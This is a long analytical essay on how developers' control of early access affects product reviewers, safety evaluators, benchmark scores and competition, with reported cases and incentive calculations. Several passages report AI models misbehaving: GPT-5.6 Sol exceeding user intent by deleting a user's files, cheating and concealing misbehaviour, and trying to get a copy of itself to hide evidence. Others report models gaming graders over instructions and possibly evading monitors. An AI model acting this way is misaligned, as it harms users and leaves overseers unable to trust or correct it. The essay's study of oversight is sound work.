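Reviewers also lose more than science reporters do if they are denied early access. A reporter removed from a journal's list can read the paper when it comes out and publish a few hours late. A reviewer without early access to a model starts work on launch day, when rivals have had weeks of practice and readers most want a verdict. A non-disclosure agreement may also stop reviewers from showing the model to anyone else, much like a close-hold embargo. But reviewers can run their own tests on the model, which reporters could not do with Séralini's rat study.

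Early testers of GPT-5.6 Sol began posting their impressions "with the eerie coordination of an NDA being lifted", according to the newsletter article *The Sol Also Rises*, and many had apparently used the model for two months. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, called it the best model he had ever used. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat and had been one of the five developers at the GPT-5 event, called it "world leading in computer use". Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted both, but noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees and that independent review was limited. Repeated invitations give a reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with a company, though Browne may simply have liked the model.

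Early testers do criticise models in public, so any pressure from developers to praise them doesn't always work. Some found Sol less intelligent than Anthropic's Fable 5. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* reported that Katie Parrott of the media company Every called GPT-5.6 "our favorite model to collaborate with" but still preferred Fable for some work. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.2 first impressions* reported that testers of that earlier model were impressed by its reasoning and coding but found it a potentially underwhelming update for casual conversation.

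More serious complaints about Sol appeared after its release. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who dismissed the early hype as biased "as always", collected users' reactions in *Better Call Sol* (2026). The entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that the model had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Another user, David Manheim, had heard that Sol was as good as Fable but found that it kept stopping and needed repeated prompting. OpenAI had disclosed in the model's safety documentation that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by deleting things.

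These reports don't show that early testers hid anything, because a few dozen reviewers can miss a rare fault as easily as safety testers can. Mowshowitz also selected the posts in his collection, many of them from people he follows, so they can't show how common the problems were.

Developers hear some criticism from early testers that readers don't. For *Behind the model launch*, Anthropic asked customers what they had found while testing Claude Opus 4.6. One said this was among the first early access periods in which he had no substantial feedback, so he presumably had complaints about earlier models. Alexandre Pesant of Lovable, which makes app-building software, described testing as "a bit of a race to discover the new rough edges". Such complaints can improve a model before launch, but the developer decides which to publish.

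All of this testimony comes from people with something to gain or lose, and none of it measures how much early access changes what reviewers write. A developer could measure this by giving the model to a random half of a group of willing reviewers two weeks early and to the rest on launch day, then comparing their verdicts once both halves had used it for the same length of time.

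## Does dependence on access weaken safety evaluations?

Lacking early access hurts a safety evaluator more than a reviewer, who can try a new model on launch day. The evaluator also needs things developers never sell, such as a version without refusals or the model's raw reasoning. The developer decides whether the evaluator will see the next model, and the evaluator knows this while writing about the current one.

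### The cost of a damaging report

Suppose an evaluator finds something that would embarrass the developer. Let *V* be the value the evaluator places on publishing it, *q* the amount by which publication raises the chance of exclusion from future models, and *F* the value of access to those models. The evaluator comes out ahead by publishing only if:

*V* > *q* × *F*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 30, *F* is 200 and publication adds 20 percentage points to the chance of exclusion. The expected loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is more than *V*, so the evaluator does better to soften the finding or leave it out. It would publish if it thought the added chance was below 15 percentage points, since 0.15 × 200 = 30.

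If the developer guarantees future access whatever the report contains, *q* falls to zero and the evaluator has a reason to publish anything of value. A partial guarantee helps less, because a developer that must invite the evaluator might still shorten the tests or withhold the version without refusals, which could put 80 of the 200 at risk.

| Arrangement | Added chance of loss | Value at risk | Expected cost of publishing |
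|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can exclude the evaluator | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Guaranteed invitation, but developer controls the tests | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Guaranteed invitation and tests | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the partial guarantee, the evaluator would publish the finding worth 30 but not one worth 10.

If every critical report carries the same risk of losing access, evaluators will still publish the most serious findings but withhold moderately serious ones. However, a developer may react more strongly to worse news, which could lead evaluators to withhold the most serious findings too. Suppose an evaluator values publishing a finding at 100 and keeping access at 200. If publishing raises the chance of exclusion by 60 percentage points, the expected loss is 120, so the evaluator would withhold the finding.

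An organisation that cares only about safety can still persuade itself to stay silent, because *F* includes the harm it could prevent by testing later models. But evaluators also have reasons to be candid. Readers stop trusting an evaluator that seems soft, and one that works with several developers loses only part of its access if one of them drops it. Evaluators can also test some models without permission. METR lists its work on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "no company involvement", while it tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers.

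Outsiders cannot observe *q*, and evaluators can only guess at it. A developer can influence a report through its choice of evaluators, the tests it allows, its control over publication, and money.

### Who gets invited

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would work inside Anthropic, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access by mid-October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). That fulfilled the promise but doesn't answer Gyges's objection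 that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This problem is separate from the fear of exclusion, because evaluators can soften a report out of friendship even if their access is guaranteed.

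People also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has another reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's November announcement of its own programme, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the rules.

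OpenAI chose four organisations for that programme: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each member of staff it sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want such checks on people working in its offices. OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic, although a critic's opinions are not among the stated grounds.

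There is no direct evidence that developers have withheld access to punish evaluators for what they published. The UK institute got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but nobody has publicly connected this with anything the institute had published.

### What evaluators may test

Most outside testing used to happen on a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs. Evaluators therefore need to see internal systems and talk to staff, which makes them even more dependent on the developer.

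Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. The pilot that OpenAI announced two months later provides less. Transluce, which is taking part, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

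Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, the team must include OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

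METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but its first assessment covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest yet using reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its voluntary decision to admit them, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

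Limits like these can make a report reassuring even when its writers aren't afraid to be critical. They may report honestly that they found no sabotage in one training run, and readers may assume the finding covers the whole company. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Its staff were not due to start until early December, so there is no such record yet.

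### What they may publish

In its earliest work with developers, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and could not share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

By August 2025 METR could publish a detailed report on GPT-5, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. When readers asked what had been removed, Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Nobody outside the two organisations can fully check that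 claim, but the list at least shows readers what kind of material is missing.

METR disclosed that its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, went through the same review, as did its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Sol report, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had "the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

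A right to block can affect a report even if it is never used, because an evaluator that expects a review may leave something out of the first draft. METR's assurance covers only changes made during OpenAI's review. There is no sign that METR left anything out beforehand, and its decision to publish the warning suggests that it was not always trying to please OpenAI.

The 2026 pilots formalize some of this understanding. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research can explain how the gaps affect what readers can judge. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential.

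Employees' statements are harder to use. Apollo Research may publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, but the team had neither a log to prove it nor confirmation from OpenAI, the report could describe a gap in the evidence but could not say that the monitor was off.

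Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which may be the ones outsiders know least about. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. The committee can act on a withheld finding, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

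Developers can also ask assessors for time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI included such a period in the seven principles for outside assessors it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies this kind of notice because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is less justified when the finding is that a company failed to follow its own safety rules, because an attacker could not exploit that in the same way.

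### Who pays

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

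METR does use "significant free tokens", meaning that developers let it run their models for free. At the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged Glasswing partners for Mythos Preview, an evaluation that generated a billion tokens would cost $125,000. Some developers have also given METR free use of their models for research unrelated to any particular evaluation, so a developer that fell out with METR could disrupt much of its other work.

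Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Apollo Research's published terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, cover disclosure but not money. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool, Watcher, so a developer it assesses could become a customer.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has the closest commercial relationship with OpenAI of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that has discussed its sale with a developer is an awkward choice to judge that developer.

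An evaluator that refuses fees has one less reason to please a developer, but it still needs access to the developer's next model to do its work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni may matter to outside evaluators too. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. A week later the three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a published letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

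Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and maintains that Korbak made every effort to follow OpenAI's internal policies as they stood while the company was still writing them.

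Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was negotiating with other companies about keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work and seemed to support it. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which she had for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, according to the letter, but it had not done so, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three denied leaking material to The Information for an article about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

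OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with several policy violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement reported by ABC News, it wrote that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, especially while the rules were unsettled. Wang's explanation doesn't involve outside evaluators. The dismissals are therefore not a clear case of punishment for helping METR, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would rule it out.

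Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four organisations it chose in November. The fear of reduced access was more accurate, though OpenAI might have offered less than Altman promised anyway once lawyers and security staff had to put his promise into practice.

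Employees who help an evaluator must weigh the risk to their jobs, much as the evaluator weighs the risk to its access. An unexplained dismissal can make the risk to employees seem greater, even if OpenAI had good grounds for it. The letter urged the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. The approved lists in the November pilot provide a clear rule, but probably not the one the letter's writers wanted.

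### Unwelcome findings and the use of secrecy

Dependence on access does not silence evaluators completely, since their reports contain a fair amount that developers dislike. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at an unusually high rate and had concealed misbehaviour. Apollo Research published joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

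In November 2026, about three weeks after the news of its employee-level access, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR wrote that the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation in response. A finding like this is partly welcome to a developer, because investors and customers can also take it as a sign that the company is ahead. Reports of cheating and concealment are better evidence of an evaluator's independence, because they are harder to use as advertising.

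Even in the Sol report, METR considered it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. A sceptic might see this as gentle treatment, although METR gave its reasons and warned in the same report that later models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitors.

Published criticism shows that evaluators can speak out, but we can't tell from it how often they hold back. By the earlier calculation, the findings they withhold would be the moderately serious ones, whose absence readers are least likely to notice.

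Confidentiality also makes some findings possible. OpenAI's private answers to METR's checklist about GPT-5 gave METR information it could not have gotten by questioning the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. OpenAI later told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A developer would share much less with an evaluator that was free to publish everything. But METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers being true and complete, and readers had to rely on METR.

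### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. How much access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator testing whether a model answers dangerous biology questions might need only its outputs, while one testing whether the model hides its intentions would have a strong case for seeing its reasoning.

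Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not describe concretely when each kind of access is necessary, so an evaluator and a developer could both accept the standard and still disagree about what access is sufficient. In that case, readers would benefit from knowing what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

AEF-1 can serve as a template for disclosures about independence. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, alongside its own independence policy. Readers could then compare those conditions with another evaluator's, instead of relying on each organisation's claim to be independent.

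The access requirement applies only to the system under evaluation, so a developer could fully comply and still refuse to show the evaluator its next model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, addresses this problem more directly by recommending continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer could still end the arrangement after a critical report, but the public would notice that the next report was missing.

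## Does early access distort benchmark scores and public rankings?

Evaluators have less room for tact in a benchmark score than in a report, because a model either solves a problem or fails to. A developer can still get a misleadingly high score by seeing the questions before its model takes the test, or by trying several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

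Epoch AI designed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to make contamination difficult. More than 60 mathematicians helped create new, unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them at launch in November 2024, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports.

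Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

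Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only in time for the o3 announcement, so for about six weeks the benchmark looked independent of any AI company. Epoch then named its sponsor but did not explain until January who owned the problems and could see the answers. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, yet many did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that it "should have pushed harder" for openness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

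Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it. It could run several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, or identify the topics its model was weak in and collect more training material on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either.

When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model did worse than OpenAI had claimed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power. It also notes that OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, called the public version "a different model"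 tuned for chat and products. Part of the gap may therefore exist because OpenAI tested a different version from the one it released, which can happen even if nobody has seen the questions.

### Did seeing the problems help?

Epoch can look for an unfair advantage by comparing OpenAI's results on the problems whose solutions the company has with its results on the rest. Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath run from hard undergraduate problems to early doctoral research, and Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, consists of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that Epoch tested before its release:

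| Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5 Pro showed no advantage on Tier 4 either. It solved eight of the 48 problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

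These comparisons would miss a moderate advantage because the held-out sets are small. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI also had every question in those tiers and lacked only some of the answers. Tier 4 is a stricter check because Epoch withheld questions as well as answers.

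OpenAI's access did help improve the benchmark. QbitAI reported that the company found more errors in the problems than expected while testing its models, and Epoch started an independent audit. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43. Epoch was right to check the whole set, because a developer has most reason to examine the problems its own model got "wrong". If Epoch had corrected only those, that developer's score would have risen more than its rivals'.

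By September 2026 Tier 4 was too easy to separate the best models, and Epoch declared it saturated. The best score had been about 5% at its launch 14 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 90.2%. Two of the 43 problems are public, and these scores amount to 40 and 37 correct answers on the other 41. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so Anthropic's result shows that a model can score very highly on Tier 4 even if its developer hasn't seen the problems.

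### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote, so it has no answer key to leak. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry statistical method, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes against the other, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

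Arena also lets developers enter unreleased models under invented names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the first three months of 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the same period, the startup Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

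Developers also learn what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. To test how much this data helps, they trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result might not apply to human votes.

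The paper is inconsistent about how much private trials raise a score. In its main text, a simulated developer gained about 50 points by testing 20 variants, but a summary box gives a gain of 100 points from testing ten. The researchers also ran a small experiment on Arena itself. They entered the same model twice without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

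Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on Arena. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

Arena rejected most of the criticism, replying that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. In Arena's own simulation, a developer that tried 50 variants and collected 3,000 votes gained about 11 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that Singh and colleagues had drawn their simulated scores from a bell curve whose width they chose themselves, and that they had failed to separate luck from real differences between variants. Arena also argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best variant.

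### How the best of 27 gets 20 extra points

A simple calculation separates luck from real improvement. Suppose a developer tests *N* variants that are all equally good, with a true score of *θ*. Each measured score differs from *θ* by a random error. The errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have a standard error of *σ*. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its average value is:

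*θ* + *m* × *σ*

Here *m* is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Arena's margins of error in the Cohere trial were about ±20 points, which implies a *σ* of about 10. For 27 variants *m* is almost exactly 2, so the published score would on average be about 20 points too high, even if no variant was better than any other.

| Variants tested | *m* | Excess if *σ* = 10 | Excess if *σ* = 5 |
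|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants matches the last column. The standard error halves when a variant gets four times as many votes, so the size of the bias depends mostly on how long the developer collects votes before choosing. Arena was also right that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, since a gap of 17 points is not unusual when each score has a standard error of 10. But a developer that picks the higher of two such scores benefits from that error.

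The calculation changes if some variants really are better than others. If their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10, the best measured score among 27 will be about 28 points above the average variant's true score. Half of that gap is a real improvement, which users will notice, and the other half is luck.

None of this proves that Meta's published score was 20 points too high, because Singh and colleagues could not see how its private variants scored. The known fault in Meta's Llama 4 entry was unclear disclosure. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download.

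Retesting the winning variant removes the bias if the new votes replace the old ones and the developer cannot withdraw the model after a bad retest. The developer did not choose the variant based on the new votes, so their errors are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. If Arena combined the old and new votes, the score would still be too high by an average of 10 points with equal numbers of each, or 2 points with nine times as many new votes as old. If the developer could withdraw the model, it could use the retest to select again.

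If a lab publishes every trial, the winner's score is still too high, but readers can see that it was the best of 27 and adjust for that. If the variants are equally good, averaging all the scores gives an estimate with a standard error of only about 2 points.

### Current rules for testing unreleased models

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three per developer at a time. Arena did neither. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Arena also gives developers visitors' conversations with those models, after removing personal data.

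Arena relies on retesting instead. If it tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes". It doesn't specify how many. In its reply to the study, it had promised to require 2,000, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or block publication of the score. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

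Epoch still tests some models before release, and it discloses who paid and who had access. Its FrontierMath page discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch reported the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and published all results "regardless of performance".

Epoch tested a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers to protect its private questions. When a developer won't let anyone else host its model, a benchmark operator has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

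The mathematicians who run First Proof, a series of tests using unpublished research problems, required a promise of zero data retention for their preliminary trials. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available on those terms (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). For the main test, they accepted only publicly available models and ran every system themselves. They published the problems, solutions and logs nine days after testing ended, and they write new problems for each round, so a developer that kept the questions would gain little.

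The people who contributed problems to First Proof also agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The project accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI and used part of the money to support its referees' research. However, the referees graded solutions labeled with random animal names and did not know which system had written each one.

When evaluators test only public models, their results arrive after the launch publicity. First Proof (2026) reported in October, about six weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, that the model had solved seven of ten new problems.

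Epoch's newest benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, has no answer key because its 68 problems, all posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The fixed list also prevents developers from reporting only their successes, a habit that the mathematician Terence Tao had criticised in AI companies' claims about mathematics. Contamination remains possible, since parts of a solution may already be in the published literature, where every developer can find them.

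## Does early access give some firms an unfair lead?

A company that gets a new model before its rivals may gain customers and keep them after everyone has the model. The size of its lead depends on how much earlier it gets the model, how much better that model is than the version its rivals can buy, and how many of the new customers stay.

Suppose a security firm uses early access to win *n* customers from a rival. Each brings in a profit of *m* a year, and a fraction *r* of them renew every year. Over time the firm earns:

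*n* × *m* × (1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + …) = *n* × *m* / (1 − *r*)

If early access wins a firm 100 customers who each pay $10,000 a year, the firm earns $1 million from them in the first year. If 90% renew each year, the firm eventually earns $10 million in total, but if only half renew, it earns $2 million. A lead of a few weeks can therefore bring in revenue for years when customers rarely switch. No Glasswing partner is known to have published the figures needed for this calculation.

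### How long did partners have the models?

Anthropic gave its first Glasswing partners Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model three days after its release because of the US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The partners' lead was 85 days if counted to that date. A few companies had a longer lead, since Anthropic was already testing Mythos with early customers when Fortune asked about it on 26 March.

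OpenAI's window was shorter, at 13 days. GPT-5.6 Sol went to about 20 approved partners on 26 June and became generally available on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). However, some reviewers had apparently used the model for two months.

| Recipients | Start of early access | Public release | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 9 June (Fable 5) | 63 days |
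| First Glasswing partners, counting to Fable 5's return | 7 April | 1 July (Fable 5) | 85 days |
| Glasswing members added in June | 2 June at the earliest | 9 June (Fable 5) | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol partners | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

These figures understate the lead in security work, because Fable 5, the public model, had stricter safeguards than Mythos 5. When users asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered most of the questions, MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Anthropic expected the safeguards to take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a firm that hunts for software flaws would get the older model most of the time. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 on the day Fable 5 came out, so they stayed ahead in security work.

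The gap widened a little when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic had added a classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI's partners had a similar advantage over the public. They could use versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

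Outside security, partners probably got less than a full 63-day advantage. Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview for defensive work, so Apple, for example, was not supposed to use it to design phones. This condition restricts CrowdStrike much less, because it sells defensive security. Partners also paid two and a half times as much per token for Mythos Preview as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost in June, though Anthropic's usage credits covered part of the bill.

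### Security firms and small banks

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security vendors were rushing to add frontier models to their products. Axios wrote that competitive advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. But it did not name a vendor that had lost business for lack of access.

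Share prices do not show whether early access gives some firms an unfair lead. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which soon became partners, fell after the March leak, as did shares in Okta and Zscaler (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic had not yet announced who would get the model, so investors were reacting to the model itself. A better test would compare the contracts won by similar firms inside and outside the programme, but no such comparison is publicly known.

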